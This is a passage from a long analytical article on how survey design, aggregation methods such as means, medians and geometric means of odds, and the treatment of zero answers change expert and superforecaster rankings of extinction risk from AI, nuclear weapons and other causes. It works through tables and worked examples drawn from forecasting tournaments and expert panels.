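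Anyone compiling a ranking of risks also has to decide where to count a disaster with two causes, such as an epidemic that people start with help from AI, and the choice can make a large difference. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports estimates by 46 experts on biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled forecasters of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments.

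Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

A compiler who classifies disasters by the weapon used would put the whole 1.5% under biology. One who assigns to AI any disaster that would not have happened without it would put 1.2 points under AI and 0.3 under biology, moving 80% of the risk from biology to AI. Safeguards also change the split. In another scenario, where AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus, the median expert's estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, which would reduce AI's contribution to about 0.1 points.

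An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is far from extinction, and the 80% may not apply to the worst cases. But the figure is useful for testing how much the rankings depend on how pandemics are classified. Moving 80% of Ord's engineered pandemic risk into the AI row would raise AI from 10% to about 12.7% and leave pandemics at 0.7%. For pandemics to take first place instead, about a third of Ord's AI risk would have to come from AI-made pandemics and be counted as pandemic risk. In the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe by 2100, moving 80% of engineered pandemic risk to AI would raise AI from 2.1% to about 2.8%, still below the 4% for nuclear weapons.

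### A percentage that was not a probability

People who report a survey's results can also misread its questions. The institute first wrote that the average LEAP expert gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. The experts had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched events.

The chance an expert gives to rapid progress can differ a lot from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". For example, an expert might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. If this expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If the expert instead expects a share of 23%, the implied chance of rapid progress is only about 4%.

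Nobody knows how many respondents noticed the difference. The question filled three and a half pages, mostly with descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one panelist later admitted answering the simpler question. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the problem. It defended the design, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas it can score forecasts against a panel vote. It could still do that if it asked each expert for a personal probability as well as a prediction of the vote.

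The choice of scenarios may also have influenced the answers. Even in the slow scenario, some household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030. Anyone who expected less still had to treat "slow" as the closest match. Three ambitious scenarios could also make fast progress seem normal, much as a list of low probabilities could make low answers seem normal.

The faulty figures have a limited effect on the ranking. LEAP asked respondents to estimate the risk of catastrophe supposing that a scenario had occurred, so AI's share of the risk in each scenario doesn't depend on those figures. But combining the scenarios into one overall ranking requires knowing how likely each one is, and the 23% and 28% can't be used for that.

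### Experts and superforecasters remain untested

The institute's follow-up tested only the public. No published experiment appears to put the same extinction questions to AI experts or superforecasters in both formats. The avalanche study also leaves to later research the question of whether professional forecasters' estimates depend on the format.

The effect may be smaller in the tournament because many of its experts had settled opinions before it began, and superforecasters work with probabilities regularly. Even without the examples about lightning and presidents, the superforecasters gave AI a median 0.0001% chance of causing extinction by 2030, so they were evidently willing to give estimates far below 1%.

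Even a smaller effect could matter. If the AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100 fell by a factor of only 1,000 in another format, it would be 1 in 33,000, and a government might reasonably treat that very differently. AI's rank, however, depends on whether its figure would fall by a larger factor than the figures for other risks. For the superforecasters, the reduction factor for AI would have to be five times the one for nuclear weapons before the two risks tied.

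The Forecasting Research Institute has made low probabilities a research priority, and in 2025 it still listed methods for improving such forecasts as future work. One possible method is to ask first for a range, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then for a more exact figure. Another is to show people what their answers imply. Someone who gives AI 2% and nuclear war 1% would be told that they consider AI twice as likely to cause extinction, and could then revise either number. This check would be especially useful for a ranking, because respondents would see the order and the margin before anyone averaged their answers.

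## The same answers averaged in different ways

The order of two risks can also change after everyone has answered, when an analyst combines the answers into one figure. Suppose five people estimate the chance that AI and nuclear war will each cause human extinction this century:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 30% |
| Nuclear war | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |

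A, B and C think nuclear war is the greater danger, while D and E think AI is. The next table combines their answers in six ways, with p₁ to pₙ standing for the n answers about one risk:

| Method | Formula | AI | Nuclear war | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 6.2% | 0.33% | AI |
| Trimmed mean | Mean without the highest and lowest answers | 0.37% | 0.20% | AI |
| Median | Middle answer in order of size | 0.1% | 0.2% | Nuclear war |
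| Geometric mean | G = (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.12% | 0.20% | Nuclear war |
| Geometric mean of odds | O/(1 + O), where O is the geometric mean of the odds p/(1 − p) | 0.13% | 0.20% | Nuclear war |
| Head count | Number of people who rank the risk higher | 2 | 3 | Nuclear war |

The estimated risk of extinction from AI is about 19 times the risk from nuclear war if we take the arithmetic mean of the answers, but half the risk from nuclear war if we take the median.

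### What each average assumes

The ordinary mean is the right summary if each person is equally likely to be the one with the correct number. E's 30% contributes 6 of AI's 6.2 percentage points. If the other four had answered zero, AI would still lead with a mean of 6%. E's answer would have to fall below about 0.54% for nuclear war to rank first.

A trimmed mean makes sense if answers at the two ends are more likely to be mistakes than insights. Without the answers of A and E, the mean for AI is 0.37%, but D's answer accounts for 90% of that. Removing another answer from each end would leave only C's, which is the median, so the median is the trimmed mean with the most answers removed. It would be the same whether E answered 0.2% or 99%.

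In a geometric mean, an answer ten times too high cancels one that is ten times too low, so very low answers matter as much as very high ones. If A had said 0.0001% instead of 0.001%, the geometric mean for AI would have fallen by 37%, to 0.08%, while the ordinary mean would have stayed at 6.2%.

But the plain geometric mean does not give consistent probabilities. The five people's answers imply chances that AI will not cause extinction ranging from 99.999% down to 70%, with a geometric mean of 92.9%. Adding the 0.12% for extinction gives only 93%. Rescaling the two figures to total 100% raises the chance of extinction to 0.13%, the same result as taking the geometric mean of odds.

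*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this method as taking the ordinary mean of the logarithms of the odds. For probabilities as small as most extinction estimates, the result is almost the same as the geometric mean of the probabilities.

A head count uses only each person's own ranking, so it is not affected when someone overrates or underrates every danger. But it counts someone who thinks one danger is slightly more likely than another the same as someone who thinks it is a thousand times more likely.

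### Answers of exactly zero

One answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are, because any product that includes zero is zero. The geometric mean of odds has the same problem.

Analysts can accept this result, replace the zero with a small positive number or drop the answer. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, accept it. Their rule returns 0% if at least one forecast is 0% and none is 100%, and 50% if a set of forecasts includes both. The choice can decide the ranking. If A had answered 0% for AI, the geometric mean would be:

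| Treatment of A's answer | AI | Nuclear war | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the zero | 0% | 0.20% | Nuclear war |
| Replace it with 1 in a trillion | 0.005% | 0.20% | Nuclear war |
| Replace it with 1 in a million | 0.08% | 0.20% | Nuclear war |
| Drop it | 0.42% | 0.20% | AI |

Dropping the zero removes the person most skeptical about AI and puts AI first. It also raises AI's median from 0.1% to 0.55%, ahead of nuclear war's 0.2%. Someone who writes 0% probably means an extremely small chance, so replacing the zero with a small number reflects that person's view better than dropping it. But no number is an obvious choice, and the two replacements in the table give results that differ by a factor of 16.

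### Why disagreement raises the mean

The five people disagree more about AI than about nuclear war, and that alone can put AI first by the ordinary mean. A convenient model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve. If s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, then

mean = median × exp(s²/2).

An order of magnitude equals about 2.3 in natural logarithms. The mean is about 14 times the median when the spread is one order of magnitude, and about 389 times the median when it is 1.5. So if two sources of risk have the same small median, the one with the wider spread has a mean about 27 times higher. If its median were 27 times lower, the two means would be about equal.

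The formula allows probabilities above 100%, which are impossible. If both medians are 0.01%, it gives a mean of 3.9% for the wider distribution and 0.14% for the narrower one. About 0.4% of people in the wider distribution would give answers above 100%, and those answers would account for most of its mean. Counting them as 100% lowers that mean to about 1.2%, roughly nine times the mean of the narrower distribution.

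A wider spread has the opposite effect at the low end. With equal medians and the same two spreads, the 5th percentile (the value that only 5% of answers fall below) for the source with the wider spread would be about one-seventh of the other source's.

### The tournament's extinction forecasts

Grilo (2024) calculated several averages of the XPT's extinction forecasts in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, using 163 answers about AI and 161 about nuclear weapons. Before averaging, Grilo converted each person's probability P for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 into a constant yearly risk, 1 − (1 − P)^(1/78). The figures below exclude answers of exactly zero.

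| Statistic | AI, yearly risk | Nuclear weapons, yearly risk | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest answer | 3.19% | 0.885% | AI, 3.6 times |
| 95th percentile | 0.593% | 0.0517% | AI, 11 times |
| Ordinary mean | 0.120% | 0.0208% | AI, 5.8 times |
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.00128% | AI, 10 times |
| Geometric mean, plain or of odds | 0.00548% | 0.000937% | AI, 5.8 times |
| 5th percentile | 0.00000121% | 0.00000897% | Nuclear weapons, 7.4 times |

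AI ranks first by every average. Over the whole period, the medians correspond to about 1% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons rank above AI only among very low answers. At the 5th percentile, the estimated risk by 2100 is about 1 in a million for AI and 1 in 140,000 for nuclear weapons.

Even that reversal depends on leaving out the zeros. Seven people (4.3%) answered zero for AI and ten (6.2%) answered zero for nuclear weapons. With the zeros included, the 5th percentile for nuclear weapons is zero, while AI's is slightly above zero. Nuclear weapons might still rank above AI at slightly higher percentiles, but the published figures don't show this.

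Grilo calls the zeros unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but supposes that the forecasters meant an astronomically low risk. Excluding the zeros did not create AI's lead, since replacing each of them with a 1 in a trillion chance by 2100 would lower both geometric means and increase the lead from a factor of 5.8 to about eight.

The results don't quite fit the lognormal explanation. Answers for AI are far more spread out than those for nuclear weapons, yet AI's lead is smaller by the ordinary mean than by the median. Almost all the extra spread is below the median, where it hardly affects the ordinary mean. The 95th percentile is 46 times the median for AI and 40 times for nuclear weapons, but the median is more than 10,000 times the 5th percentile for AI, compared with about 140 times for nuclear weapons.

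Individual answers strongly affect both means. The highest answer for nuclear weapons, equivalent to a 50% chance of extinction by 2100, accounts for about 28% of the mean for that risk. The highest answer for AI, equivalent to a 92% chance, accounts for about 17% of the mean for AI.

Converting to yearly risks before averaging gives such answers extra weight. If one person says 1% by 2100 and another says 92%, the ordinary mean is 46.5%, but averaging their yearly risks and converting back gives about 72%. A rough check shows that AI would still rank first without this conversion. Grilo's percentiles imply that the mean of the original probabilities is at least about 2.3% for AI. The mean for nuclear weapons is at most about 1.6%, because averaging yearly risks and converting back never gives a lower figure than averaging the original probabilities.

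Grilo combines superforecasters and experts, separating them only when counting zeros. Superforecasters gave six of the seven zeros for AI and eight of the ten for nuclear weapons, so they may also have given many of the other very low answers. Only medians are available here for the separate groups. The superforecasters' median for AI is five times their median for nuclear weapons, and the AI experts' median for AI is also five times the nuclear experts' median for nuclear weapons. The college graduates' medians for the two risks are equal.

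None of this covers the tournament's question about catastrophe, for which superforecasters' median was 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. Using the ordinary mean instead could reverse that ranking. If the answers were lognormal and those about nuclear weapons had a spread of half an order of magnitude, AI would have the higher mean once the spread of answers about it passed about three quarters of an order of magnitude. The calculation counts answers above 100% as 100%.

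### The case for the ordinary mean

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary mean when one expert or model is roughly right but nobody knows which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive the same result from an ambiguous question. If a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts, and the two meanings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true, the mean of the two.

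By this reasoning, E's answer matters even if E is probably wrong. If each of the five people has a one in five chance of being right, there is a 20% chance that the risk from AI is 30%, which alone adds 6 percentage points to the expected risk. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is about 500 million, compared with 11 million using the geometric mean of odds. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the expected value.

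The ordinary mean also gives probabilities that add up to 100% when exactly one of several events must happen. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three such events. Three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The ordinary mean gives every event 33.3%, but the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, a total of 97.5%.

For extinction risks, the gap can be much larger. If AI and nuclear war cannot both cause extinction, each person's total for the two risks is the sum of their two estimates. The geometric mean of the five people's totals is about 0.58%, but the separate geometric means for AI and nuclear war add up to only 0.32%. The ordinary means add up to 6.55%, which is also the ordinary mean of the totals.

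The tournament's figures have the same pattern. Grilo also gives averages for extinction from any cause and from natural causes other than pathogens. The ordinary means for AI, nuclear weapons and these natural causes add up to about 90% of the mean for any cause. With geometric means, the share is only about 48%. Pathogens and causes outside the table account for some of the gap in both cases, but they can hardly explain why it is so much bigger with geometric means.

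Rescaling the results so that they total 100% would solve the problem in the three-event example. But the figure for one event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others. In a ranking of existential risks, adding a row for nanotechnology could change the estimate for AI even if nobody had changed their mind about it.

### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds object that the ordinary mean barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. Suppose one person says 10% and another says 0.1%. The ordinary mean is 5.05%. If the second person had instead said 0.01%, a tenfold drop, the ordinary mean would be 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%. A specialist with a strong reason for a very low number therefore has a real effect on the geometric mean.

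*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this method as averaging the experts' evidence. Conveniently, when new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, the method gives the same result whether the analyst updates before or after averaging. If a discovery doubled everyone's odds that AI will cause extinction, the geometric mean of the five experts' odds would rise to 0.27% either way. The ordinary mean would be 9.7% if the analyst updated first and 11.7% if the analyst averaged first.

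Defenders of the ordinary mean can answer that new evidence should also change how much we trust each expert. E gave extinction through AI a higher probability than the other experts did, so E had the most reason to expect evidence for it. If the analyst gives more weight to experts who expected the evidence, the ordinary mean comes to 11.7% in either order. This removes the inconsistency, but the analyst must reweight the experts whenever new evidence appears.

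One very high estimate can badly distort the ordinary mean. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery, with nine putting it at 1 in 100 million and one at 1 in 10. The ordinary mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like an excellent bet. The geometric mean of odds is roughly 1 in 20 million.

Another reader replied with a case that has the same numbers but a different right answer. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine base their estimates on the length of the sequence and the size of a typical virus's genome, and say about 1 in 100 million. The tenth has checked a database, found the sequence in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid, and says 1 in 10.

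The dispute about AI is largely about which of these cases it resembles. A skeptic sees someone who gives AI a 30% chance of causing extinction as like the person who misunderstands the lottery, while a worried researcher sees them as like the one who checked the database. No formula can distinguish the two from the numbers alone, so anyone choosing an average is also judging how far to trust the people with extreme answers.

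Tammet and colleagues show that the geometric mean of odds is exact in some special cases, such as when two forecasters have independent evidence but both report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. If their probabilities are instead well calibrated, any average is too cautious. For example, if two people start from even odds and each reach 80% on independent evidence, their combined evidence supports 94%.

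That result is of little use for existential risk, because respondents' evidence is far from independent. Multiplying their odds would count the same arguments many times.

### The case for the median

The median protects a survey against jokes, typing errors and careless answers at both ends, because changing one answer moves the median no further than the next answer above or below it. It is also easy to explain, since half of the respondents gave that figure or more.

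This protection is a drawback when the extreme answers are serious. *Metaculus and medians* gives the example of a monkeypox outbreak, for which Metaculus's median forecast was about 250,000 infections and the mean of the same distribution was about 1.7 million. For deaths, the median was 541 and the mean was 2,316. The median might suit a headline, but a health agency that used it to order vaccines would ignore how bad the worst outcomes could be.

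Joke answers should be less common in the tournament, where people had to explain their forecasts, than in a quick public poll. That weakens the argument for reporting only the median, though not for reporting it alongside other summaries. For public polls, where answers of 50% may mean little more than "I don't know", the median is safer than the ordinary mean.

### Which average has been most accurate?

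Combining forecasts improves accuracy on short-run questions, but no simple average is consistently the best. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the tournament participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters.

On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds was slightly more accurate than the median or the ordinary mean of the forecasts. Its average squared error, or Brier score, was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the ordinary mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved all three scores by at least 0.013, which is more than the 0.008 gap between the best and worst methods.

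Tests on language models don't clearly favor either the ordinary mean or the geometric mean of odds. Peng and colleagues combined forecasts from 1,121 pairs of models, each weaker than the best model in its comparison group. The ordinary mean matched or beat the best model in 70 cases and the geometric mean of odds in 52. But the geometric mean came within 5% of the best model's score more often, in 375 cases against 345. A weighted sum of probabilities, with each model's weight learned from past questions, did far better, matching or beating the best model in 315 cases.

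*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that averaging log-odds did not consistently outperform averaging probabilities. The paper also explains why the ordinary mean is a safe choice under the Brier score. Squared errors grow faster than the errors themselves, so the mean forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. In the five-person example, if AI does not cause extinction, the individual penalties average 0.018 and the penalty for the mean is 0.004. This guarantee does not cover how the mean compares with other averages.

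Some researchers move the geometric mean of odds further from 50% by multiplying the average log-odds by a number above 1. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Applying the same multiplier to every risk cannot change the ranking, but it can change the estimates a lot. With a multiplier of 1.5, the five people's estimate for AI falls from 0.13% to 0.005% and their estimate for nuclear war falls from 0.20% to 0.009%.

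We can learn little about extinction from these tests, because most of the questions involve less extreme probabilities, for which the methods give similar results. Checking only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50% would be even less informative. Tammet and colleagues prove that for any two forecasts, the ordinary mean and the geometric mean of odds fall on the same side of 50%.

If researchers had fifty comparable, independent extinction risks, they could easily test whether 6.2% or 0.13% was the better estimate. If each risk had a 6.2% chance of happening, there would be only about a 4% chance that none did. Nobody can collect fifty such risks, but researchers could ask several hundred short-run questions about rare events on which forecasters differ by factors of a hundred or more. The results would show whether the few people who give high answers are usually more like the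 lottery player or the person who checked the database.

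## How far answers differ for each source of risk

The choice of average changes the tournament's combined figure for extinction from AI by a factor of up to 22, but the individual forecasts differ far more. Using the tournament's public data, the writer titotal found that the highest of the 88 superforecasters' forecasts for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of exactly zero.

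*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that the tournament's largest disagreement was about AI. But the gap between the highest and lowest answers gives no reason to think that people disagree more about AI than about nuclear war, because it depends on only two people and is larger for nuclear weapons. Among superforecasters and experts together, the nonzero answers for AI ran from about 1 in 100 billion to 92%, or 11.0 orders of magnitude. Those for nuclear weapons ran from 1 in a trillion to 50%, or 11.7 orders of magnitude.

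### Percentage points and orders of magnitude

A better measure would not depend on two people, but it also needs a scale. Suppose these are the lowest and highest estimates for three sources of risk:

| | Lowest | Highest | Gap in percentage points | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.01% | 10.01% | 10 | 3 |
| Source B | 40% | 50% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Source C | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 3 |

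The last column gives the range in orders of magnitude, which is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest. A and B have the same range in percentage points, but the highest estimate is 1,001 times the lowest for A and only 1.25 times the lowest for B. A and C have the same range in orders of magnitude, but A's range in percentage points is 100 times as wide as C's.

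The gap in percentage points matters to someone deciding how much to spend. With eight billion people alive, the gap amounts to 800 million expected deaths for both A and B, but only eight million for C.

For a ranking, the ratio usually matters more. If everyone puts a fourth source at 1%, everyone agrees that B ranks above it, but people disagree about whether A does. But a wide range in orders of magnitude doesn't always put a rank in dispute. Everyone places C below 1%, even though they disagree about how far below.

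Percentage points also hide most of the disagreement among people who give low answers. Half of the superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% or less, so their answers look almost identical on an ordinary chart, even though some differ by a factor of more than 100 million.

The logarithmic scale understates differences between high probabilities. Extinction estimates of 50% and 99% are only 0.3 orders of magnitude apart, although the first implies a chance of survival 50 times as high as the second. Expressed as odds (1 to 1 and 99 to 1), they would be about two orders of magnitude apart. This matters for the few AI experts who considered extinction nearly certain.

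A standard deviation in percentage points can be especially misleading. The tournament's report gives a standard deviation of 2.6 points for superforecasters' answers about extinction from AI by 2030, which is 26,000 times the median of 0.0001%. One superforecaster had initially answered 21.9%. One such answer among 87 answers near zero would produce a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so the published figure may mostly reflect one person's opinion.

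### Is AI the most disputed risk?

The 5th and 95th percentiles in Grilo's *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* give a fairer comparison, because they exclude the lowest and highest 5% of answers. The table converts Grilo's yearly risks back into total risks for 2023 to 2100, combines the answers of superforecasters and experts, and leaves out answers of zero. Non-human causes are asteroids, solar flares and similar events, but not natural pandemics.

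| Source of risk | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Gap in percentage points | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.00009% | 1.0% | 37% | 37 | 5.6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.0007% | 0.10% | 4.0% | 4 | 3.8 |
| Non-human causes | 0.000015% | 0.005% | 1.0% | 1 | 4.8 |

Answers differ most about AI, whether the spread is measured in percentage points or orders of magnitude. The second-widest spread is for nuclear weapons in percentage points and for non-human causes in orders of magnitude.

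The 95th percentile answer is about 390,000 times the 5th for AI, 66,000 times for non-human causes such as asteroids, and 5,600 times for nuclear weapons. The ratio for AI is therefore about 70 times the ratio for nuclear weapons, but only six times the ratio for non-human causes. If the answers followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviations would be about 1.7 orders of magnitude for AI, 1.5 for non-human causes and 1.1 for nuclear weapons. These conversions are rough because the answers about AI are clearly lopsided.

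The figure for non-human causes is surprisingly high, given that experts and superforecasters had almost the same median for them. Individuals within each group still differed enormously.

Answers about AI are more spread out than answers about nuclear weapons, and almost all of the extra spread lies below the median, among people who think the risk is very low. Relative to the median, high estimates for AI extend no further than those for nuclear war. Answers about non-human causes spread about equally far in both directions, 2.3 orders of magnitude above the median and 2.5 below.

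These figures also depend on leaving out answers of zero. If those are included, the 5th percentiles for nuclear weapons and non-human causes fall to zero, so their gaps become infinite on a logarithmic scale, while AI's gap stays finite. This is weak evidence that AI is the least disputed of the three, because a small number of people who round down can decide the result.

The comparison leaves out engineered pandemics, which existential risk researchers usually rank second to AI, because the main tournament did not ask about extinction from pathogens. The claim that AI estimates are the most scattered has therefore not been tested against estimates for engineered pandemics.

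### Group by group

Combining superforecasters and experts can exaggerate the spread of answers, because part of it comes from differences between the groups. To avoid this, titotal took the base-10 logarithm of every forecast and calculated two measures of spread for each group separately. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so a value of 5 means that the 75th-percentile forecast is 100,000 times the 25th. The standard deviation describes the typical distance from the average logarithm. If it is 2 and the logarithms follow a bell curve, about two thirds of forecasts are within a factor of 100 of the geometric mean.

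Zero has no logarithm, so titotal plotted zeros as 1 in a quadrillion, left them out of the standard deviations and kept them in the interquartile ranges. Counting zeros this way affects the standard deviation more than the interquartile range. Suppose 82 of 88 superforecasters give answers with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude around a typical answer of 0.1%, and the other six answer zero. Counting those six as 1 in a quadrillion would raise the standard deviation from 2 to about 3.6, but the interquartile range only from 2.7 to about 3.0. Counting them as 1 in a trillion instead would give the same interquartile range. The interquartile range becomes unreliable only if a quarter or more of the group answers zero, because the lower quartile is then whatever number the analyst substitutes.

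| Group | Answers about AI by 2100 | How the sources compare |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | From highest to lowest, 11 orders of magnitude | More spread out for AI than for nuclear weapons or non-human causes |
| 29 AI experts | Mostly between 0.1% and near certainty, with two far lower | About as spread out on AI as superforecasters, and more so on nuclear weapons |
| 14 nuclear experts | Less spread out than their answers about nuclear weapons | Slightly more spread out for nuclear weapons than for AI |
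| 15 general existential risk experts | Within one or two orders of magnitude | Less spread out than the other groups |
| General public | Much wider interquartile range than for other sources | Nearly the same standard deviation for every source |

Within every group, answers to every question differed by at least about an order of magnitude. The AI experts' median of 3%, for example, was 12 times their lower quartile of 0.25%. Overall, titotal concludes that estimates for AI tend to be "somewhat more spread out" than estimates for other causes, a much weaker claim than the 11 orders of magnitude might suggest.

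By interquartile range, members of the public disagree far more about AI than about the other sources of risk, but by standard deviation they disagree to a similar extent about all of them. Answers of zero may explain part of this difference, since the interquartile range includes them and the standard deviation does not.

The exception among nuclear experts deserves little weight. The group has only 14 people, so the quartiles depend on the third or fourth answer from each end, and one unusual reply can change the standard deviation considerably. titotal lists these experts' median for extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 as 3%, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives 0.55%. The 3% is the same as the AI experts' median for AI, so titotal may have mixed up two sets of answers. If so, the opposite of the finding about nuclear experts could be true.

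The general existential risk experts agree with one another more than any other group does, but only on a logarithmic scale. The 59 AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 show a similar pattern. The middle half of their answers about extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause ran from 14% to 50%, a range of 36 percentage points but less than 0.6 orders of magnitude. Members of both groups are debating whether a very large risk is two or three times larger still. Most superforecasters' answers about AI are close together in percentage points but far apart in orders of magnitude, so they disagree about whether the risk is worth considering at all.

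### Earlier dates divide people more

Superforecasters' answers about AI were more spread out for 2030 than for 2100. The same was true of their answers about nuclear weapons, but the difference was smaller. AI experts' forecasts of extinction from AI by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. General existential risk experts nearly agreed about 2100 but were sharply divided about 2030. Only the public's answers had a similar spread at every date.

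The gap between experts and superforecasters also depends on the date. For AI and nuclear weapons, the table compares the median among experts on that risk with the superforecasters' median.

| Extinction by | AI, ratio | AI, gap in points | Nuclear weapons, ratio | Nuclear weapons, gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 200 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 2050 | 37 | 1.1 | 12 | 0.11 |
| 2100 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 0.48 |

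As Karger and colleagues write, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters especially about AI's long-run threats, if the gap is measured in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, the disagreement about AI is greatest for 2030 and shrinks by a factor of 25 by 2100, when it is barely larger than the disagreement about nuclear weapons. A survey that asks only about 2100 would miss most of the difference between the ratios for AI and nuclear weapons.

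Estimates rise with later dates but cannot exceed 100%, which explains some of this narrowing. A group's median of 3% can rise by only about 1.5 orders of magnitude, while a median of 0.02% can rise by 3.7. The 100% limit cannot explain disagreement among people whose answers are all far below 1%, so the reasons behind the forecasts also matter.

### Disagreement is not the same as uncertainty

The figures so far measure how much people differ from one another, not how unsure each person is. Three people might put the risk from nuclear war at 0.5%, 1% and 2%, while each admits that anything from 0.01% to 20% would be reasonable. Three others might put the risk from AI at 0.001%, 1% and 50%, each convinced that the other two are badly wrong. The second group would disagree more than the first despite being surer of their own answers.

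Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are a real example. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, gave an 80% range of 2027 to 2195 for the arrival of superintelligence. Eli Lifland, another forecaster on the project, gave 2028 to 2165. A month later, the AI safety leaders gave their median dates for human-level AI, and half of these fell between about 2032 and 2037. The milestones and the types of range differ, but people's median dates can evidently fall within a few years of one another even when individuals' own ranges span more than a century.

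LEAP measures both kinds of variation for some of its questions about AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, experts gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for quantities such as the share of American work hours that AI will assist. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's three numbers, combined the curves and divided the total variance into two parts:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

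Across all the questions that allowed forecasters to answer with a range, uncertainty within each forecaster made up 49% of the variation, and disagreement between forecasters made up 51%.

In the forecasts of work hours for 2030, disagreement between experts was about as large as the typical expert's own uncertainty. The middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. The typical expert's own range, using the medians of the lower and upper percentiles, was 9% to 28%.

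The split varies by question and date. Each forecaster's own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variation in work hours for 2025 but 53% for 2030. For the share of new drug sales from drugs discovered with AI, the figure was 41% for 2030 and 48% for 2040. The method also requires guessing the shape of each person's curve below the 25th percentile and above the 75th, where the most extreme outcomes lie.

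None of this applies directly to extinction. The LEAP questions concern quantities that will have a definite value, such as a percentage of work hours, while extinction either happens or does not. In its 2026 survey on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of single probabilities for catastrophe and does not separate uncertainty from disagreement.

Applying the same formula to single probabilities would be misleading. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% and another at 10%. The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p is p(1 − p), which averages 0.0455 for the two people, while the variance between their probabilities is only 0.0025. The formula would attribute about 95% of the variation to uncertainty and 5% to disagreement, although one estimate is 100 times the other. This is because it counts the unpredictability of the event itself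 as uncertainty, even if both people are completely sure of their probabilities.

To usefully separate each respondent's uncertainty about extinction from disagreement between respondents, a survey would need to ask a different question, such as how far respondents expect their own probability to move after a year of study. The tournament's data could provide a rough substitute, because participants forecast the same risks at several stages. An analyst could compare how far each person's answer moved, in orders of magnitude, with how far apart different people's answers were. Few people changed their minds much, but they may have been stubborn rather than confident, so small movements would not prove that individual uncertainty was small.

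LEAP's split appears to have no published equivalent for nuclear or pandemic risk. The 2024 survey of nuclear specialists and the 2025 study of biosecurity risks both report group medians of single probabilities. The typical forecaster may therefore be just as unsure about nuclear war as about AI, and AI estimates may differ more only because people start from more varied views of the technology.

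## Studies of why people disagree about AI

People could disagree about AI for at least six reasons, and each predicts a different pattern in their answers:

| Possible reason | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| AI has no track record to start from | People agree about dangers that do have one, such as asteroids |
| People hold a few opposed pictures of the future | Answers form clusters, with few answers in between |
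| People expect AI to progress at different speeds | The gap closes when everyone supposes that advanced AI arrives by a certain date |
| People read the question differently | The gap closes when everyone uses the same detailed definition |
| Some people are pessimistic about everything | Those most worried about AI also give high figures for unrelated dangers |
| Some answers are careless | The gap closes when people spend weeks on the question |

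The lack of a track record explains at most part of the disagreement, since individual answers about asteroids and similar causes also varied widely.

### Eight weeks of debate

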